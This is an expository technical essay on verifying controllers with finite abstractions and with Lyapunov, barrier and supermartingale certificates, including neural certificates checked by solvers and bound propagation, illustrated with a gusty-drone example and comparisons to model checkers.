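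When the commenter asked in 2023 for research that combined learned coarse-graining with formal verification, Dalrymple pointed to one paper, *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues, 2020). The paper combines reinforcement learning with a finite model, but the cells form an ordinary grid, and the model is an ordinary MDP with a separate error term.

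A learning algorithm practises on the continuous system but observes only which cell the system is in, and it receives a reward when it meets the specification. The algorithm treats the system as a finite MDP, and standard algorithms such as Q-learning are known to converge to the best controller for a finite MDP. Nobody has to write the finite model down or even know the system's equations.

The link back to the continuous system is an error bound. For any controller that acts on the cells, the probabilities of success in the two models differ by at most

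ε = T · δ · H · L

Here T is the number of steps, δ is the diameter of the cells and L is the size of the region that the specification covers. H limits how quickly the probabilities of the next state vary with the present state, and it is the only thing the user must know about the system. If the learning algorithm converges, its final controller is within 2ε of the best possible one for the continuous system.

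In one experiment, a controller had to keep a room between 19 and 21°C for ten steps. The best controller for the finite model succeeded with a probability of about 0.975. With cells of 0.01 degrees, ε was 0.247, so the best probability for the real room could be as low as 0.73. With cells of 0.05 degrees, ε was 1.23, which is useless as a bound because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The formula gave a tighter bound on a traffic problem, where ε was 0.016 for the smallest cells.

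For the drone in the original corridor, cells of width 0.1 give an ε of about 160. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take around 640,000 cells, although the interval method needs only a few to prove a much smaller probability of failure. The formula assumes the greatest error everywhere and adds it again at every step. The interval method uses each cell's own error, and errors in places the drone almost never reaches hardly affect the result.

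The convergence guarantee is also weaker than a proof about a particular controller, because it describes what happens if training continues indefinitely. In the room experiment with cells of 0.1 degrees, the algorithm estimated a success probability of 0.978 after a million episodes. The best possible value in the finite model was 0.975, so the estimate was too high to use safely as a bound. Someone would still have to verify the controller after training.

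The largest experiment in the paper is a seven-variable model of a BMW that has to avoid an obstacle on a motorway. For this model, Lavaei and colleagues trained a neural network instead of using a grid. They show 100 simulated runs and acknowledge that no convergence guarantee is available for this kind of learning. The paper therefore supports Dalrymple's claim that learning, coarse-graining and formal guarantees can work together on small problems. It does not resolve the commenter's doubt about large ones, and its method does not learn the coarse-graining, which the commenter had asked about.

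### Learning the abstraction

There are two ways for an AI to learn the coarse-graining, with different consequences for the guarantee.

An AI can learn how to group the states, while a verifier computes the intervals from the world model. The proof above works for any division into groups, so a bad grouping only loosens the bound. But the verifier must establish limits that hold for every state in each group, which is harder for an irregular shape than for a box.

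The other way is to learn the probabilities from sampled runs. This is the only option when nobody knows the system's equations, and *DARSY* (2026) is a recent tool for such cases. But a sample can be unrepresentative, so the intervals and the final bound are correct only with a certain confidence, such as 99%. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses sampled data for some systems and, for others, a limit on how fast the dynamics can change. Using this limit can enlarge the reachable regions so much that the model includes transitions that never appear in the samples.

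Current algorithms either take a long time to build a small finite model or quickly build one that is too large to analyse without a lot of computation. Abate thinks learning could avoid this trade-off. An AI first builds a model from samples, and a solver with access to the full equations then checks whether it is valid for all other states. This is already close to the search for a certificate, since the AI proposes the finite model and the solver checks it.

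Abate nevertheless recommends finite models only where they suit the problem, and otherwise prefers certificates that are functions of the original continuous state and need no cells. These certificates may avoid the explosion in the number of states, but Gracia and Lahijanian warn that one common kind, the barrier certificate, tends to give looser bounds than a finite model.

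## What can a certificate prove without visiting every state?

A certificate of this kind is a function of the state, and the checker confirms a condition on how that function changes in a single step. The condition must hold at every state, but algebra can often prove this for all states at once. A claim about entire trajectories then follows by induction. For example, the water tank's depth stays between 40 and 60 forever because no single step takes it outside that range.

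Abate calls the conditions a *proof rule* and the function that meets them a certificate. Each type of specification needs its own proof rule, but mathematicians have to prove only once that the rule's conditions imply the specification. For each new system, it is then enough to check that a function meets those conditions. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes general proofs, written in the proof assistant Lean, for the rules it uses.

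### Systems without chance

Without gusts, the drone in the corridor follows x⁺ = 0.5x and should return to the centre line from anywhere. A Lyapunov function can prove this. For a closed loop x⁺ = F(x) with a resting point at 0, it is a continuous function V that meets three conditions:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every other x.
- V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x other than 0.

For the drone, V = x² works, because one step turns x² into 0.25x². In general, V keeps falling along a trajectory but can never go below zero, so its values approach a limit. If this limit were above zero, the state would stay at least some minimum distance from the resting point. V would then fall by at least some fixed amount at every step and eventually become negative, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and the state approaches the resting point.

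This argument also needs the trajectory to stay in a bounded region where the conditions hold. A *level set* of V, the set of all states where V is at most some number, can serve as this region because V never rises, so a trajectory that starts inside cannot leave. If the conditions hold only near the resting point, the proof covers only starting states in a level set that fits inside that area. If the conditions guarantee only that V never rises, not that it falls, the rule proves that a trajectory starting near the resting point stays near it, but not that it gets there.

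Computer scientists use a similar object, the *ranking function*, to prove that a program terminates. Its value falls at every step and cannot fall forever.

A barrier certificate proves safety. It is a function B with these properties:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) ≥ 0, B(F(x)) ≥ 0 too.

The first and third conditions ensure that B is never negative along a trajectory, so the trajectory never enters an unsafe state. For the tank, B(h) = 10 − |h − 50| describes the band in this form, since it is non-negative exactly when the depth h is between 40 and 60. Since the households' demand is unknown, the third condition must hold for every possible demand.

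When time is continuous, a trajectory cannot jump over the line where B = 0, so checking the states on that line is enough. Cao and colleagues give an example with two variables, in which the system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay more than 1 away from the point (2, 2). A language model proposed a controller together with B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. All starting states are inside this circle and all unsafe states are outside. On the circle, B rises at a rate of at least 0.3, so the system always moves back inwards. The checker also had to confirm that the controller's commands stay within their permitted range. The equations of motion contain a cosine and a cube, but the proof doesn't require solving them.

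These rules apply to a closed loop, which includes one particular controller. Control engineers also use control Lyapunov functions, which prove that a suitable action exists in every state. That helps in designing a controller, but it would not show that a trained network takes the suitable action.

### Bounding a probability

With gusts, x² is no longer a Lyapunov function, because it is zero at the centre line and any gust makes it positive. The rules for random systems therefore use E[V(x⁺)], the value of V after the next step, averaged over all gusts.

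A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. If the quantity also never becomes negative, then by *Ville's inequality* the probability that it ever reaches a level γ is at most its starting value divided by γ. For example, a gambler who enters a fair game with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, because otherwise she could leave with more than £1 on average by stopping at £100.

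If a function V of the system's state is never negative, is at least γ at every unsafe state, and does not rise in expectation from any safe state, then the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most V(x₀)/γ, where x₀ is the starting state.

No function can make this rule useful for the drone. At every step there is a tiny chance that a gust blows the drone into a wall, and this chance never falls below a certain minimum. Given unlimited time, the drone is certain to hit a wall, so the best bound the rule can give on the probability of a crash is 100%.

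The specification covers only 100 steps, however, and a more generous rule allows V to rise a little at each of them. Suppose that V ≥ 0 and, for some constant c,

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) + c

The probability that V reaches γ within N steps is then at most

(V(x₀) + cN) / γ

*A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) uses such bounds both to verify controllers and to design them. The proof in *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) adds to V an allowance of c for each remaining step, so the total after k steps is V(xₖ) + (N − k)c. In the next step, V can rise by at most c in expectation while the allowance shrinks by c, so the total is a supermartingale. It starts at V(x₀) + cN, and Ville's inequality then gives the bound.

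To apply the rule to the drone, take V = x² first. The walls are 2 metres from the centre line, so γ = 4. The gusts have mean 0 and variance 0.01, which gives

E[V(x⁺)] = 0.25x² + 0.01 ≤ x² + 0.01

so c = 0.01. The drone starts at x = 0, and the bound is (0 + 0.01 × 100)/4 = 0.25. This proves that the drone touches a wall with a probability of at most 25%.

With V = x⁴, γ is 16 and the expected value is

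E[V(x⁺)] = 0.0625x⁴ + 0.015x² + 0.0003

This exceeds x⁴ by at most 0.00036, reached when the drone is about 9 centimetres off-centre. The bound is 0.00036 × 100/16 = 0.00225, or 0.225%.

An exponential function does far better. For V = exp(25x²), the expected value after a step is √2 · exp(12.5x²). The rise is largest at the centre, where it is 0.414, while γ is e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. The table also gives the results for the stricter specification from the discussion of grids, where the drone must stay within half a metre of the centre line:

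| Certificate | c | Bound, limit at 2 m | Bound, limit at 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 25% | none (above 100%) |
| x⁴ | 0.00036 | 0.225% | 58% |
| exp(25x²) | 0.414 | about 10⁻⁴² | 8% |
| True probability | | below 10⁻⁶² | 0.15% |

In the wide corridor, the true probability of hitting a wall is negligible because the walls are about 17 standard deviations from the centre of the drone's long-run distribution. Someone who tried only x² would still refuse to fly the drone. A steeper function helps because it is very large at the walls but hardly rises with the ordinary jitter near the centre.

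A better proof rule can also tighten the bound, but here it helps less than changing the function. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* has a second rule that limits the percentage by which the expected safety margin may shrink at each step. For x² in the wide corridor, this rule lowers the bound from 25% to 22%, while switching to x⁴ lowers it by a factor of 100.

In the narrow corridor, none of the three functions matches the 0.8% from a ten-cell grid. Replacing the 25 in the exponential with 33 lowers the bound from 8% to 2.3%, still worse than the grid. With only one variable, a grid takes little computation, so there is little reason to prefer a certificate.

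### A hundred drones

Certificates become more attractive as the number of variables grows. For n drones, each in its own corridor with its own independent gusts, the certificate can be the sum of exp(25x²) over all the drones. If any drone touches a wall 2 metres away, its term alone makes the sum at least e¹⁰⁰. The starting value and c are both n times as large as for one drone, so the bound is also n times as large. For a hundred drones it is still about 10⁻⁴⁰. The sum then has a hundred terms, but the calculation for one of them covers the rest. A grid with 40 cells for each drone would have about 10¹⁶⁰ cells.

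Examples like this support Abate's preference for certificates over finite models. A certificate doesn't require building a graph of states, so the difficulty is in finding the function. For this he proposes *neural proofs*, in which a trained neural network serves as the certificate and a solver checks it. He claims only that certificates could mitigate state explosion.

That caution seems right, because the hundred drones are an easy case. They never affect each other, so the certificate splits into separate terms. If they shared one corridor and had to avoid each other, the certificate would need terms that combine several positions. A general polynomial of degree four in a hundred variables has about 4.6 million coefficients, far fewer than 10¹⁶⁰, but someone has to find them, and degree four may not be enough. The condition on each step must also hold throughout a hundred-dimensional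 space, which can be hard to check even if the formula is short.

### Reaching a goal

A drone that never takes off is perfectly safe, so specifications often require the system to reach a target as well as avoid the unsafe states. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this, the *reach-avoid supermartingale*. To prove that the system reaches the target before any unsafe state with probability at least p, where p is below 1, the function V must satisfy four conditions:

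- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- There is some ε > 0 such that E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

For p = 99%, for example, V must be at least 100 at every unsafe state.

The proof uses the value of V along a trajectory, frozen at 0 if the system reaches the target, or at 1/(1 − p) if V gets that high first. One of these must happen eventually, because a nonnegative quantity cannot keep falling by ε in expectation forever. By Ville's inequality, V reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. So with probability at least p, the system reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state.

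Suppose a gust has blown the drone 1 metre off-centre, and it must return to within 0.2 metres of the centre before it touches a wall. V = x² is 1 at the start and 4 at the walls, and outside the target it falls by at least 0.02 in expectation. Setting 1/(1 − p) = 4 gives p = 75%. V = x⁴ is 16 at the walls and gives p = 93.75%. With no time limit, a strong gust is inevitable, but the proof still holds because the task ends when the drone reaches the target.

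A deterministic system can never leave a level set of its Lyapunov function. Random gusts can push the system out of any level set, so the certificate only limits the probability that it climbs from the starting level to the unsafe one. The method therefore cannot prove p = 100% when there are unsafe states, because V would have to be infinite in those states.

### Specifications about the whole future

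Some requirements apply for as long as a system is in service. For example, a delivery drone should return to its charging station whenever its battery runs low. Such requirements are *ω-regular properties*, a large class of specifications about infinite behaviour. The class includes everything that can be expressed in linear temporal logic, the usual language of model checking. Safety and reaching a target are simple examples.

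A verifier translates the specification into an automaton, a small machine that runs alongside the system and records what has happened so far. The requirement then becomes one or more *Streett pairs* (A, B). Each pair means that if the combined system visits A infinitely often, it must also visit B infinitely often. For a drone, A could be "battery low" and B "charging".

*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificates for these properties. For each pair, a non-negative function V must satisfy conditions on its expected change:

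- In A but outside B, it falls by at least some ε > 0.
- In B, it rises by at most some constant M.
- Everywhere else, it does not rise.

Every step with a low battery lowers V by at least ε, and only charging can raise it. Since V cannot become negative, the battery cannot run low infinitely often unless the drone also charges infinitely often.

These certificates could prove only that a property holds with probability 1. Two groups extended them to other probabilities in 2025. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) add a region I and a second function V₀, which is at least 1 outside I and whose expected value does not rise inside it. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the system ever leaves I from its initial state x₀ is at most V₀(x₀). The conditions on V then need to hold only inside I, and the specification holds with probability at least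 1 − V₀(x₀). The same method applied to the negated specification gives an upper bound on that probability.

They tested this on a gambler who wins £1 with probability 0.51 and loses £1 otherwise, until she is ruined. If she starts with £10, she is eventually ruined with a probability of about 0.670. The solver Z3 searched for polynomial certificates of different degrees and found these lower bounds:

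| Degree of polynomial | Proven probability of ruin | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 0.380 | 9 s |
| 3 | at least 0.545 | 10 s |
| 4 | at least 0.601 | 24 s |
| 5 | at least 0.621 | 88 s |

Higher degrees give better bounds but soon take much longer. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy could prove a bound of 0.6702 by hand, using a certificate built from powers of 49/51, the ratio of her chances of losing and winning. This worked because they recognised the form of the answer, which no one can count on with a trained neural controller. The problem is also tiny, with a single number as its state.

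*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) reports that even state-of-the-art solvers struggled to compute its certificates, and suggests learning as one alternative. Changing the proof rule can also make the search easier. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) weakens the requirement that the certificate function be non-negative, and reports that searches for functions of a fixed form then succeed substantially more often.

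### Does a true property always have a certificate?

A search may fail to find a certificate because none exists, even when the property is true. A proof rule is *complete* if every system with the property has a certificate that satisfies the rule.

The basic safety rule for unlimited time is complete. To prove this, let V(x) be the true probability that the system ever becomes unsafe when it starts from x. V is 1 at unsafe states. From a safe state, its expected value does not change, because the chance of failure now is the average of the chances after the next step. V therefore satisfies the rule with γ = 1, and the resulting bound is exact. However, writing V down requires already knowing the probability of failure, so completeness does not help find a certificate.

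Earlier rules for ω-regular properties were incomplete if the certificate had to assign a single number to each state. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) illustrates this with a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. She can borrow without limit, but while she is in debt the coin is slightly biased against her. With probability 1, she eventually falls into debt and stays there forever.

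The budget argument cannot prove that she will eventually go into debt, even though a fair coin makes this certain. The proof would need a function that falls by at least ε in expectation at every step while she is solvent. If the function starts at V, she can remain solvent for at most V/ε steps on average. But with a fair coin, the average time until she goes into debt is infinite, so no such function exists.

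Abate and Ichtchenko split the proof into parts. One part shows that, however large her debt, her chance of ever becoming solvent again is at most some fixed number below 100%. For example, if she wins each coin toss with probability 0.45 while in debt, she gets out of a $1 debt with probability about 82%. Another part shows that she always falls into debt eventually. In the example, she has at least an 18% chance of never recovering each time this happens, so eventually she falls into debt and stays there.

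The second part also needs a certificate, but its expected value does not have to fall. They use her wealth plus one, which reaches zero when she is $1 in debt. Until then, each toss leaves the expected value unchanged, and the actual value falls by 1 with probability one half. Under their rule, a dependable chance of falling is enough, even when the average waiting time is infinite.

Abate and Ichtchenko prove that this approach works for every ω-regular property. For each Streett pair, the system must have an *absorbing region*, like debt in the casino, from which the probability of returning to A is below 1 by at least some fixed margin. If the property holds with probability less than 1, there is also a region that the system might leave, as in the 2025 method. They show that suitable regions always exist. Their certificates are complete for properties that hold with probability 1. For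 other probabilities, the certificates can prove lower bounds arbitrarily close to the true value. If a property holds with probability 99%, for example, some certificate proves that the probability is at least 98.999%.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme helped fund this work, but the theorem does not yet cover the programme's typical systems. The completeness result for the certificates applies only when the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, like the gambler's dollars. It does not cover the drone, whose position is a real number. The split into parts still works for systems like the drone, but nobody has a complete rule of this kind for proving that they eventually reach a region. The theorem also assumes that every uncertainty in the closed loop has a known probability, so it does not cover the water tank with its unknown demand. It does not limit how complicated a certificate may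 be or provide an algorithm for finding one.

Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, had already found certificates that are complete for every Markov chain when the property holds with probability 1. These certificates assign a probability distribution to each state instead of a number. Abate and Ichtchenko consider them hard to automate because existing search methods look for functions that assign a number to each state. Their own certificates are functions of this kind, but adapting the search methods to them is still an open problem.

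Training a controller may already produce part of what such a search needs. Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly estimate a *value function*, the total future reward expected from each state, with later rewards counting for less. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) reward the controller whenever the system is in B, or in a region where it will never visit A or B again. The expected value rises as the system approaches such a state, so subtracting it from the highest possible value gives a quantity that falls. They prove that this quantity is a certificate for the Streett pair if the property holds with probability 1 and the expected waiting time has an upper limit. In the lending casino, the expected waiting time has no upper limit. They tested the idea on small grid worlds, where they could compute the value function exactly and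 check the certificate's conditions at every state. A network trained on a continuous system would only approximate the value function, and even a small error could violate the conditions somewhere.

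## How do neural networks find certificates, and what does checking them cost?

A certificate must satisfy its conditions at every state, but a neural network trains on a finite number of examples. Training therefore produces only a candidate, and a verifier must prove that the candidate also satisfies the conditions everywhere between the examples.

The older algebraic methods avoid this problem but apply to fewer systems. Sum-of-squares programming, for example, computes a polynomial certificate by rewriting its conditions as sums of squares, which can never be negative. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that this generally works only if the system's equations are also polynomials, and that the user must choose carefully which terms the certificate may contain. One standard test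 problem with only two variables reportedly has no polynomial barrier of this kind below degree six. Neural networks can represent a much wider range of functions, and the range grows with the size of the network.

### Guess, check and correct

Most neural certificates come out of a loop called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), which programmers first developed for generating software:

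1. Sample some states and compute what can follow each of them.
2. Train the network until it satisfies the conditions at all the samples.
3. Let a verifier search the whole state space for a violation.
4. If the verifier finds one, add this counterexample to the samples and go back to step 2. If it proves that there are none, the network is a valid certificate.

Training works by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network violates the conditions. For a supermartingale V that must fall by at least ε in expectation, the loss at a sampled state x can be

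max(0, E[V(x⁺)] − V(x) + ε)

This term is zero if V falls by enough and otherwise equals the shortfall. Similar terms penalise values that are too high at the starting states or too low at the unsafe ones.

In a harder version of the earlier task, the drone must return from 1 metre off-centre to within 0.1 metres of the centre line, rather than 0.2, before it touches a wall. The learner samples the distances 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and proposes V = x². The expected fall in V in one step is 0.75x² − 0.01, which is positive at all four samples. But the verifier finds a counterexample at 0.11 metres, where V is expected to rise by about 0.001 because, this close to the centre, the gusts add more to x² than the controller removes.

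The learner now has to change V near the target, and x² + 0.5|x| works. It falls by about 0.003 at 0.1 metres and by more at every greater distance. Its value is 1.5 at the start and 5 at the walls, so the drone reaches the target before a wall with probability at least 1 − 1.5/5, or 70%.

The loop is not guaranteed to end, because training can get stuck or each correction can create a new violation somewhere else. Vertovec and colleagues call the learning step "inherently challenging and somewhat heuristic". They first train the network to separate safe states from unsafe ones, with an extra penalty for the unsafe states it rates as safest. They then gradually add the condition about how the system moves. They also use an automatic search to choose the training settings.

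The loop can also train a controller together with a certificate for the resulting closed-loop system, so the proof covers the controller that will run. Abate describes FOSSIL, a software tool that can do this. Its developers released it in 2021 and extended it as FOSSIL 2.0 in 2024.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

FOSSIL's verifier is an *SMT solver*, which works like the SAT solver in IC3 but can also handle formulas containing numbers. The solver receives the negation of the conditions, which for the drone describes a position between the target and the wall where V does not fall by ε. Any solution is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists shows that the certificate is valid.

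This is convenient because the same solver can handle many kinds of system and gives exact counterexamples, but the formula contains the entire network. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the solver may have to check two cases for each neuron. With 64 neurons there are up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, although a good solver can rule out most of them early. Smooth neurons have no separate cases, but the solver then has to deal with nested non-linear functions.

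### Checking a grid with a margin

Another approach is to check the condition at grid points and require a safety margin that covers the gaps between them. The margin depends on a function's *Lipschitz constant* L, an upper limit on how fast the function can change. Its values at two points a distance r apart differ by at most L · r.

With V = x² and the original target of 0.2 metres, the expected fall in V is 0.75x² − 0.01, which changes by at most 3 per metre anywhere in the corridor. If the grid points are 1.2 centimetres apart, every position is within 0.6 centimetres of a grid point, and the expected fall there is at most 0.018 smaller than at that point. The smallest expected fall at any grid point outside the target is 0.02, so the expected fall is at least 0.002 everywhere outside the target. The check takes about 300 grid points.

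Žikelić and colleagues used such a grid to check their reach-avoid supermartingales. For a trained network, nobody has a simple formula for the fall. The verifier instead computes a Lipschitz constant L_V for the certificate and another, L_F, for the closed loop. Moving a distance r then changes V(x) by at most L_V · r and E[V(x⁺)] by at most L_V · L_F · r, so the margin has to be

L_V · (1 + L_F) · r

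For the drone, with V held at 4 beyond the walls, this gives 4 × 1.5 = 6 per metre instead of 3, so the grid needs twice as many points. For a deep network the overestimate can be much larger, because a simple method multiplies the limits for all the layers, as if every layer changed at its fastest rate at the same state.

Proving a higher success probability also requires a finer grid, because V must be steeper. To prove a probability of 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 at the start to a million at the unsafe states. If the start and the unsafe states are a metre apart, V must rise by an average of almost a million per metre. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2025) have the network represent the logarithm of the certificate. The natural logarithm of a million is only 13.8, so the network's output can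 be far less steep. The proof rule must change too, because its condition still concerns the expected value of V, not of its logarithm.

### Bounding a whole region at once

*Bound propagation* computes limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a region. It starts with the limits on the inputs and calculates limits for each layer in turn. If the resulting limits don't prove the condition, the verifier splits the region and tries again on the parts, where the limits are tighter. This procedure is called *branch-and-bound*.

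For V = x² and the target of 0.2 metres, a verifier can start with the whole stretch from 0.2 to 2 metres. The smallest value of V there is 0.04, and the largest expected value after a step is 1.01. This doesn't prove that V falls, although it does, because the two numbers belong to opposite ends of the stretch. The verifier splits the stretch in half, and after four splits it has a proof:

| Distance from centre | Smallest V now | Largest expected V next |
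|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 2 m | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 0.65 to 1.1 m | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 0.425 to 0.65 m | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.3125 to 0.425 m | 0.098 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 to 0.3125 m | 0.040 | 0.034 |

The other side of the corridor is a mirror image, so ten regions replace the 300 grid points. The regions are large where V falls steeply and small only near the target, where the condition barely holds.

Bounding values with straight lines instead of fixed numbers avoids some of the splitting. Take the expression x − 0.5x for x between 1 and 2. If the verifier bounds the two terms separately, it finds that the first is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so it can prove only that the difference is at least 0. If it keeps both as functions of x, they combine to 0.5x, which is at least 0.5. *Linear bound propagation* does this for a network by enclosing each neuron's output between two lines. For example,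 if the input y to a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 3, the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.75(y + 1).

Vertovec and colleagues extended the method to control barrier functions for systems that move in continuous time. Here the condition concerns the rate at which the barrier B changes as the system moves, which is the gradient of the network multiplied by the system's velocity. The verifier therefore needs limits on the gradient as well as on the output. The gradient is itself a product with one factor for each layer, so the method has to bound many products. It uses a simple trick. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, and therefore

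ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀

The right-hand side contains no product of a and b, so linear bounds on each of them give a linear bound on ab. The verifier also replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation plus a proven bound on its error. It then processes many regions at once on a graphics card. It can prove that a region satisfies the condition or that a region violates it, and a violation gives the learner a counterexample.

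They tested this on six problems and compared it with dReal, an SMT solver for non-linear formulas, on four of them. Both methods checked the same trained networks, and the whole comparison ran on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
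| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no comparison |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no comparison |

On the problems that dReal finished, bound propagation was over 300 times faster. But the last problem needed about 2,000 times as many regions as the first, with a network of the same size, while the largest network needed fewer than 10,000 regions. Bound propagation has made large networks much easier to check, and the system that the certificate describes now matters more than the size of the network. All six systems are small, with two state variables in four of them, three in one and four in another.

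### The exponential cost comes back

A certificate doesn't require a list of states, but if the verifier covers the state space with a grid or a set of regions, the number of grid points or regions can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The drone's grid has about 300 points. An equally fine grid for six variables has about 7 × 10¹⁴ points, far more than the 4.1 billion cells of the six-variable finite model. Even with only ten regions per variable, six variables would give a million regions.

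Random disturbances make checking harder. If V is x² and the gusts are normally distributed, algebra gives the exact expected value of V after a step. If V is a trained network, the verifier generally has to divide the gusts into ranges as well. It bounds the expected value from above by multiplying the probability of each range by the largest V that the range can lead to, then adding up the results. The number of combinations of ranges also grows exponentially with the number of independent disturbances.

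Checking a certificate does take much less memory than using a finite model. The interval model had to keep all its cells in memory together, because the probability for each depends on the others. A verifier can check each region of a certificate separately and discard it before moving to the next, or divide the regions among thousands of processors. The exponential growth therefore returns mostly in computing time rather than memory. Computing time is easier to add, but no number of processors can keep up with exponential growth for long.

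The verifier is also part of the trusted core. An SMT solver or a bound-propagation tool is far larger than the few hundred lines of code that Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind for a checker.

Choosing a certificate with a simple shape can reduce the computation needed to check it. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, train controllers to keep a system inside a polytope, a region with flat sides. They build a larger system in which a single point represents the whole region, much as the pair of numbers (40, 60) represents the tank's band of depths. They then check the sign of the motion only at that point, which avoids a search over a grid. They still need interval analysis and neural network verifiers to construct the larger system so that it covers all the states in the region, and they consider only regions with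 flat sides.

Abate describes a method that replaces the SMT solver's exhaustive check with a statistical argument based on the same samples used to train the certificate. It scales better and doesn't require a model of the system, but the result holds only with a given level of confidence.

### A contest with model checkers

The most direct comparison between learned certificates and model checking is on circuits, because mature model checkers for circuits already exist. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and their co-authors trained small networks as certificates for hardware designs and tested them against four conventional tools.

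The specifications require certain events to keep happening. For example, a buffer that repeatedly fills up to seven packets and then empties must be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. To prove that it is full infinitely often, one assumes that from some moment on it is never full again. The certificate is a ranking function that falls at every clock cycle while this assumption holds. Here it counts down from 14 to 1 as the buffer empties and refills. The function cannot fall forever, so the buffer must become full again, which contradicts the assumption.

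For a general specification, a standard translation produces an automaton that watches for violations. The ranking function V must never rise, and must fall whenever the automaton is in one of its marked states. Any violation would visit these states infinitely often, which is impossible if V falls every time. The loss for a sampled step from r to r′ is

max(0, V(r′) − V(r) + ε·m)

where m is 1 in a marked state and 0 otherwise. The samples come from simulations with random starting states and random inputs.

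After training, the program rounds the network's weights so that the network needs only whole-number arithmetic, which solvers for circuits handle well. An SMT solver then looks for a single step that breaks the rule. Because the solver checks the rounded network, rounding can invalidate a certificate but cannot make the solver accept a false one.

The standard network had two hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons. The tests consisted of 194 tasks, made by varying the size of ten common designs, with a limit of five hours for each task:

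| Tool | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Neural model checking | 180 |
| Commercial tool X | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC | 57 |
| Commercial tool Y | 0 |

nuXmv and ABC had been the best performers on this type of specification in the hardware model-checking competition, so they were serious opponents. With a limit of under eight minutes per task, the neural method already solved as many tasks as nuXmv did in five hours.

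The neural method's lead over commercial tool X comes from three designs, a seven-segment display, a delay circuit and a Gray-code counter, where it solved 36 more tasks. The two tied on four designs, and tool X did better on the other three. One of these was a VGA display controller, where tool X solved all ten tasks and the neural method solved none because training stalled before the loss reached zero. On a serial transmitter, the conventional tools finished every task in under a second, while the neural method took a few minutes. All 194 tasks are variants of ten designs, and according to the paper, the results may not carry over to others.

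Training usually finished within five minutes, and within one minute in 70% of the tasks. Only four tasks needed a counterexample from the solver, since the random samples had covered the important cases. Checking took longer than training in 97% of the tasks, and over ten times longer in almost half of them, the reverse of what Dalrymple's proposal leads one to expect. The proposal is still viable, because training and checking together took less time than conventional model checking on most tasks. But a more powerful AI would have saved little time here unless it had found certificates that were easier to check.

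The results show that a learned certificate can outperform an industrial model checker at verifying circuits. They do not transfer directly to a drone in gusty wind, because the circuits have a finite number of states and no probabilities. The method also cannot show that a design is faulty, since the specification may still be true when training fails or the solver rejects the network.

The original method covered only *liveness*, the requirement that desired events eventually happen. Proving safety requires an inductive invariant instead of a ranking function. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, later extended neural model checking with the aim of proving both liveness and safety.

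### Reusing what the controller has learned

Abate and colleagues proved in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that a reinforcement learner's value function can supply the certificate if the rewards are suitable. Using the rewards described earlier generally requires knowing the regions where the system will never visit A or B again, which is unrealistic for most controllers.

An alternative design needs only the specification. It gives a reward in B and a penalty in A outside B, and discounts future rewards only when the system leaves one of these states. The reward must be large enough to outweigh the penalties collected before the next visit to B. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and at most seven penalties expected before that visit, the reward must be at least 8.4 times the penalty.

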